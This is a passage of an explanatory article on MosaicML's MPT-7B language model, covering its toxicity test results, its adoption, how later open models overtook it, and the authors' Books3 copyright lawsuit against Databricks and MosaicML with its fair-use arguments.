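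Meta later ran some of the missing tests. On prompts designed to provoke hateful text, 22.3% of MPT-7B's outputs were toxic, compared with 23.0% of LLaMA-7B's. MPT-7B gave truthful and informative answers to 29.1% of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 27.4% for LLaMA-7B. So a business would have had about the same problems with toxic and false output from either model. MPT-7B-Instruct was somewhat less toxic, at 16.3%, possibly because its fine-tuning data included some of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

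The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat produced practically no toxic text in the same test, which showed how much more a developer could do to prevent it. Human raters also used rules written by Meta to judge answers to about 2,000 prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. The MPT chat models broke these rules more often than Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, and ranked near Vicuna, which LMSYS had built on LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the rules probably favoured Meta's own models.

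### Who used it

The first reactions were mostly enthusiastic. Willison called the release "a very convincing demo" of MosaicML's training service, and Frankle agreed that it was "a demo in some sense". The hosts of Latent Space presented MPT-7B as the new state of the art among commercially licensed open models. Venigalla described the base model as essentially a recreation of LLaMA-7B.

StoryWriter caused more trouble. Frankle said that one critic in particular had objected to the use of Books3. Hollywood's writers had also gone on strike, partly over AI-generated material, at almost the same time as MosaicML released a model for writing fiction. Against this background, StoryWriter spent a few hours under a non-commercial licence. Frankle felt that using licences to close things off went against the spirit of open source. He said that in hindsight he might have demonstrated the long context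 with a coding model instead.

MPT-7B had more than 3.3 million downloads by 26 June 2023, according to Databricks' announcement of the MosaicML purchase. BigDATAwire's *Databricks’ $1.3B MosaicML Buyout* (2023) attributed the figure to the company. That is over 60,000 downloads a day, but the number of users must have been much smaller, because an automated system can download the same weights every time it starts.

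People kept downloading MPT-7B after it lost its technical lead. The 2025 study chose most of its models by their downloads in the 30 days to 1 February 2025, and it included both the base model and StoryWriter. Nearly two years after release, they were still among the thousand or so most downloaded models in their size range on the leaderboard.

Some developers used MPT-7B to avoid LLaMA's licence terms. OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes both images and text, used LLaMA-7B in its first version and MPT-7B in a new version in June 2023. LLaVA, another image-and-text model, had a version based on MPT-7B-Chat within days of MPT-7B's launch, but that version still could not be used commercially because MPT-7B-Chat had its own non-commercial licence.

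Most chatbot developers stayed with LLaMA. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) lists eight fine-tuned models built on LLaMA, three of which came out the month after MPT-7B, and only one built on MPT-7B, MosaicML's own Chat. The list is incomplete and would have missed models that companies kept private. But it suggests that researchers and hobbyists, who could accept a non-commercial licence, saw little reason to switch.

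Frankle told Latent Space that very few MosaicML customers would start from MPT-7B's weights either, and that most would use the same model design and settings to train on their own data. Replit had done this before MPT-7B was finished. So whether the training recipe worked mattered more to MosaicML's business than whether MPT-7B beat LLaMA-7B.

### How others overtook it

MosaicML released a larger model, MPT-30B, in June 2023 and said it matched OpenAI's GPT-3. In Meta's tests, MPT-30B had the same strengths and weaknesses as MPT-7B. It was better at code than LLaMA-33B, but its MMLU score of 46.9 only equalled LLaMA-13B's, a model less than half its size.

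Databricks announced its purchase of MosaicML a few days later. The $1.3 billion price, paid in stock, included retention packages for staff. MosaicML had raised only $64 million from investors. MPT-7B may have helped raise the price, but it probably didn't prompt the deal. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Fortune (2023) that the companies had been partners for about a year and that Databricks had been considering a purchase for a few months. Databricks (2023) announced the deal's completion on 20 July.

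By then Meta had removed the main reason for choosing MPT-7B by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes this change as a way to encourage collaboration and new applications. The smallest Llama 2 model was trained on twice as many tokens as MPT-7B and could take in twice as much text. It scored 45.3 on MMLU and beat MPT-7B in every group of Meta's tests except code.

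Llama 2's licence was still more restrictive than Apache 2.0. Users had to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and they could not use the model's output to improve competing language models. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. Few businesses were that large, but a company that wanted the fewest conditions could still prefer MPT-7B.

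MPT-7B lost its lead in both licensing and code within six months of its release, when the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 in the autumn of 2023. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported an MMLU score of 60.1, more than twice MPT-7B's. The model also beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every test they ran and solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems, about double MPT-7B's share in the Cerebras tests.

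Databricks also moved on from MPT, releasing DBRX, a new general-purpose model that its MosaicML team had helped build, in March 2024. MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* quotes Frankle presenting DBRX much as MosaicML had presented MPT-7B, as proof of what customers could do with the company's tools. MosaicML's Hugging Face page no longer offers any MPT models.

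## Can the licence settle the rights in the books used for training?

The licence cannot settle the rights in the books, because a licensor can grant only the rights it holds and MosaicML did not own the copyright in the books it trained on. Apache 2.0 gave users whatever rights MosaicML had in its code and weights. If training on the books infringed copyright, the licence could not undo the infringement, just as the publisher of an anthology cannot license a story whose author never agreed to its inclusion.

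Apache 2.0 also leaves this risk with the user. The licensor provides the work "as is", without any warranty of title or non-infringement, so MosaicML did not promise that it had all the necessary rights or that using the model would not infringe anyone else's. Some sellers of AI services agree to pay a customer's legal costs if a copyright owner sues. A business that downloaded MPT-7B for free has no such promise under the licence.

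### Where the books came from

Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, compiled Books3 in 2020 from Bibliotik, an unauthorised online library. The Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), in a case against the AI company Anthropic, describes Books3 as a pirate library from which an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 unauthorised copies of books. Each copy came as plain text with a filename, so anyone could easily rebuild the separate books.

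EleutherAI included Books3 in The Pile, a large open dataset. Meta then trained LLaMA on Books3 and on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The company Together built RedPajama to imitate LLaMA's training data, so it used the same two sources for RedPajama-Books. As a result, developers could freely download a dataset that contained recent novels.

RedPajama-Books was a small part of MPT-7B's training data, but MosaicML went through the collection more than once, so the model must have trained on practically every book in it.

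Hugging Face withdrew Books3 in October 2023 after reports of copyright infringement. MPT-7B had been out for five months by then, and removing a dataset does not change the weights of models already trained on it.

### The authors' lawsuit

On 8 March 2024, the writers Stewart O'Nan, Abdi Nazemian and Brian Keene sued MosaicML and its new owner, Databricks, in federal court in San Francisco. A second group, including the young-adult author Jason Reynolds, sued that May, as Law360 reported. The court combined the suits as *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, before Judge Charles Breyer. The writers want to represent a class of copyright owners.

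The authors also made claims over Databricks' later model, DBRX, which Breyer dismissed in August 2025. They then asked to amend their complaint, citing newly disclosed evidence, and Breyer agreed early in 2026. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, Databricks objected that the new complaint alleged copying only during DBRX's early development, not in its training. In April, Breyer refused to dismiss the new complaint. Weld (2026), in *Judge Lets AI Copyright Claims Against Databricks Proceed*, reported that Breyer found the complaint sufficient, which means only that the authors may try to prove their claims.

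There is much less dispute about what happened with MPT-7B. In Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May, the two companies admitted that MosaicML:

- downloaded RedPajama-Books and Books3 and put copies in cloud storage
- trained MPT-7B, MPT-30B and StoryWriter on RedPajama-Books
- fine-tuned StoryWriter on a filtered fiction subset of Books3.

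They also admitted that they had not asked the authors for permission or paid them. They said they didn't need to, because the copying was fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They denied distributing datasets to MosaicML's customers. The companies blacked out some details in the public version of the answer, including some of what else they did with the data.

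Both sides then asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide points without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The authors want the court to rule that MosaicML infringed their copyright by acquiring and distributing copies of their books, while the companies want it to rule that their use was fair.

Breyer had not ruled by 6 December 2026. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that the court, without giving a reason, moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December, when it will be held by video. Breyer will also consider whether to exclude two witnesses' testimony and whether to accept briefs from outside groups. There is no trial date.

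### Fair use and the earlier rulings

US judges weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The dispute over MPT-7B is mostly about the purpose and character of the use and its effect on the market. The defendant has to prove that its use was fair, so Databricks and MosaicML can't win just by showing that the authors' evidence is weak.

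Breyer has three main rulings on AI training to compare.

| Case | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Anthropic trained its Claude models on books it had bought and scanned and on pirated books | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Meta trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries | Fair use, on the evidence these authors presented |
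| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | ROSS trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries | Not fair use |

The first two rulings came from Breyer's own court, the Northern District of California, and he doesn't have to follow either. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* notes that both judges left open whether different economic evidence could have changed the result. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Kadrey* ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, favoured Meta largely because the authors suing had not shown harm to the market. They have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A decision by the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from this court, would bind Breyer.

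The ROSS case is less similar. ROSS built a competitor to Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) revised his earlier ruling and granted most of Thomson Reuters' motion on direct infringement. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the Third Circuit also rejected ROSS's fair-use defence on 29 September 2026, but distinguished the search tool from generative AI. That court covers a different part of the country, so its decision doesn't bind Breyer either. But it does show that a company can lose on fair use when it trains on a competitor's material to build a competing product.

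### Did training have a new purpose?

A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely replace the original. The Computer and Communications Industry Association and two other industry groups argued in a brief supporting the defendants (CCIA, 2026) that developers copy books to extract statistical relationships between words. Nobody reads the copies made for training. The resulting model can answer questions, sort documents or detect fraud, which novels can't do. The groups also pointed out that lawyers and doctors use long-context models to review large files, and credited MosaicML with pioneering that ability.

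The publishers' trade bodies supported the authors. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) argues that developers want books precisely for their expression, meaning the choice and order of words. Copyright protects that expression, but not the facts or ideas in a book. The motion distinguishes Google Books, which copied whole books to make them searchable but showed only short snippets, from a language model, which uses expression to produce more expression.

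MosaicML trained MPT-7B, a general model, mostly on text other than books, but fine-tuned StoryWriter on novels to write fiction. This makes it much easier to argue that StoryWriter has the same purpose as the novels it was tuned on. Breyer could find the base model's training fair and StoryWriter's fine-tuning unfair without contradicting himself.

The sides also disagree about whether the models reproduce the books. The defendants say that theirs do not, citing an expert's tests. The Association of American Publishers quoted the expert as calling the test method "not a realistic simulation" in a declaration. An unrealistic method could either weaken or strengthen the defendants' evidence. If the expert prompted the models with passages copied from the books, for example, the test would be more likely than ordinary use to bring out memorised text.

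The publishers also cited two 2026 studies in which researchers extracted long passages of books from language models. In one, they found that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, which could be relevant to StoryWriter. But the researchers tested much more advanced models, so the results don't show how much MPT-7B or StoryWriter memorised. MPT-7B's weights take up about 13 gigabytes, while a trillion tokens of text would take up roughly 4,000, so the model can't have stored most of its training text word for word. It could still have memorised some passages, especially from famous books that are widely quoted online.

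### Does an unauthorised source matter?

The authors argue that a good purpose for training doesn't excuse MosaicML's use of pirated copies. *Bartz* partly supports them. Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies for its central library, as BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* explains. He also doubted that downloading from a pirate site could ever be fair use when a lawful copy was available, but he did not decide the case on that basis.

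In *Kadrey*, Chhabria reasoned instead that calling a download piracy assumes the copying was unlawful, which is what the fair-use test is meant to decide. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Shadow Library Strategy* (2025) treats this as a direct split between the two judges.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, and a technology industry group supported Databricks on this point. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) gives the example of a reporter who lies to get access to a politician's private papers, where the public may still have an interest in reading what the reporter found. The two groups also warned that a rule about sources would endanger research on open datasets scraped from the web, since these inevitably contain some infringing material that the researchers did not collect.

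That warning applies better to RedPajama-Books than to Books3. MosaicML downloaded RedPajama as a large, mixed dataset that another company had assembled, but for StoryWriter it chose the fiction in Books3, a collection of full-text books. That choice makes it harder to describe the books as an accidental part of a web-scale dataset, though neither fact settles whether the copying was fair.

Much may also depend on why MosaicML kept its copies. Copies made only to train a model look like the training copies that Alsup accepted, while a permanent collection kept for any future use would look more like Anthropic's library. The DBRX claims raise a similar problem, because Databricks says that any copying was not part of that model's training. If so, it can't rely on DBRX's training to justify the copying.

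### What counts as harm to the market?

A model that printed out a whole novel would plainly compete with it. The authors' broader theory, called market dilution, is that AI can produce so many new books that human authors sell fewer, even if none of the new books copies theirs. Chhabria took this seriously in *Kadrey*, while Alsup compared it in *Bartz* to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create more competing authors.

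The Association of American Publishers cited research showing that the number of e-books published each month had tripled since ChatGPT's release. It also cited an August 2026 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found that revenue per book fell most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. Chhabria found this kind of evidence missing in *Kadrey*. But OpenAI asked the court in a separate suit to strike the study, and the authors' lawyers notified Breyer about the dispute.

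These figures also cover the whole market, so they don't show that MPT-7B or StoryWriter lost any author a sale. StoryWriter's epilogue to *The Great Gatsby* was muddled and unlikely to take readers from novelists. But judges can consider what would happen if many companies did the same thing, so the weakness of one early model doesn't defeat the argument.

CCIA and its partners replied that copyright protects authors from copying, not competition, and that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has accepted dilution as a harm. EFF gave the example of Naomi Novik, who learned to write through fan fiction and later published fantasy novels that compete with other fantasy novels. Nobody would call those sales a copyright harm. The publishers answer that no human reader can learn from 197,000 books and then produce new ones by the million.

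The authors could also have lost licence fees. The publishers' brief lists many deals in which AI companies pay for text, but nearly all date from May 2024 or later, at least a year after MosaicML trained MPT-7B. The law allows judges to consider potential markets, so the late start doesn't rule out a claim of lost fees. The brief also estimates the market for AI training data at $7.47 billion, but that figure includes images, video and audio, so it is a poor guide to the market for books.

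A more basic problem with counting lost fees is that MosaicML owed a fee only if it needed permission, which is what the judge has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost fees as a harm. EFF added that licensing can't work at the scale of the web, where millions of people own small pieces of text. This is true of web pages but less persuasive for books, many of which have a publisher that is easy to find and used to selling rights.

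### What a ruling would mean for users

People who use MPT-7B's weights are not defendants, so a judgment would not order them to pay anything or delete the many copies they already have. If the authors win, Databricks and MosaicML could owe damages, and the authors could ask the court to stop the two companies from distributing the models.

The reasons for a ruling would matter more to users than who won. If a court found that MosaicML should not have downloaded Books3, it would be ruling on something users never did. A finding that the training itself infringed copyright would be more worrying, but it would still be about MosaicML's copying of the books.

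The most serious outcome for users would be a finding that the weights contain infringing copies. The publishers cited legal scholars who argue that models can store near-exact copies of parts of their training text. If a court accepted that about MPT-7B, downloading or sharing the weights could be a new act of copying or distribution. In the United States, a user who knew nothing about the books could still be liable for infringement, although ignorance can reduce the damages. Breyer may not need to decide whether the weights contain infringing copies to rule on the pending motions.

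A win for Databricks would help users but would not protect everything they do with the model. Someone who used MPT-7B to generate a close copy of a novel could still infringe its copyright. A firm that fine-tuned the model on more pirated books would have to defend its own copying. Other judges could disagree, and courts outside the United States would apply their own laws.

The parties could also settle, as Anthropic and the authors did in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. A settlement would end the case without answering the legal question, and if it released only Databricks and MosaicML, it would give users no protection. A business also can't avoid the issue by choosing Instruct or Chat over StoryWriter. Those two variants didn't have StoryWriter's extra fine-tuning on fiction, but MosaicML built all three from a base model that had already been trained on RedPajama-Books.
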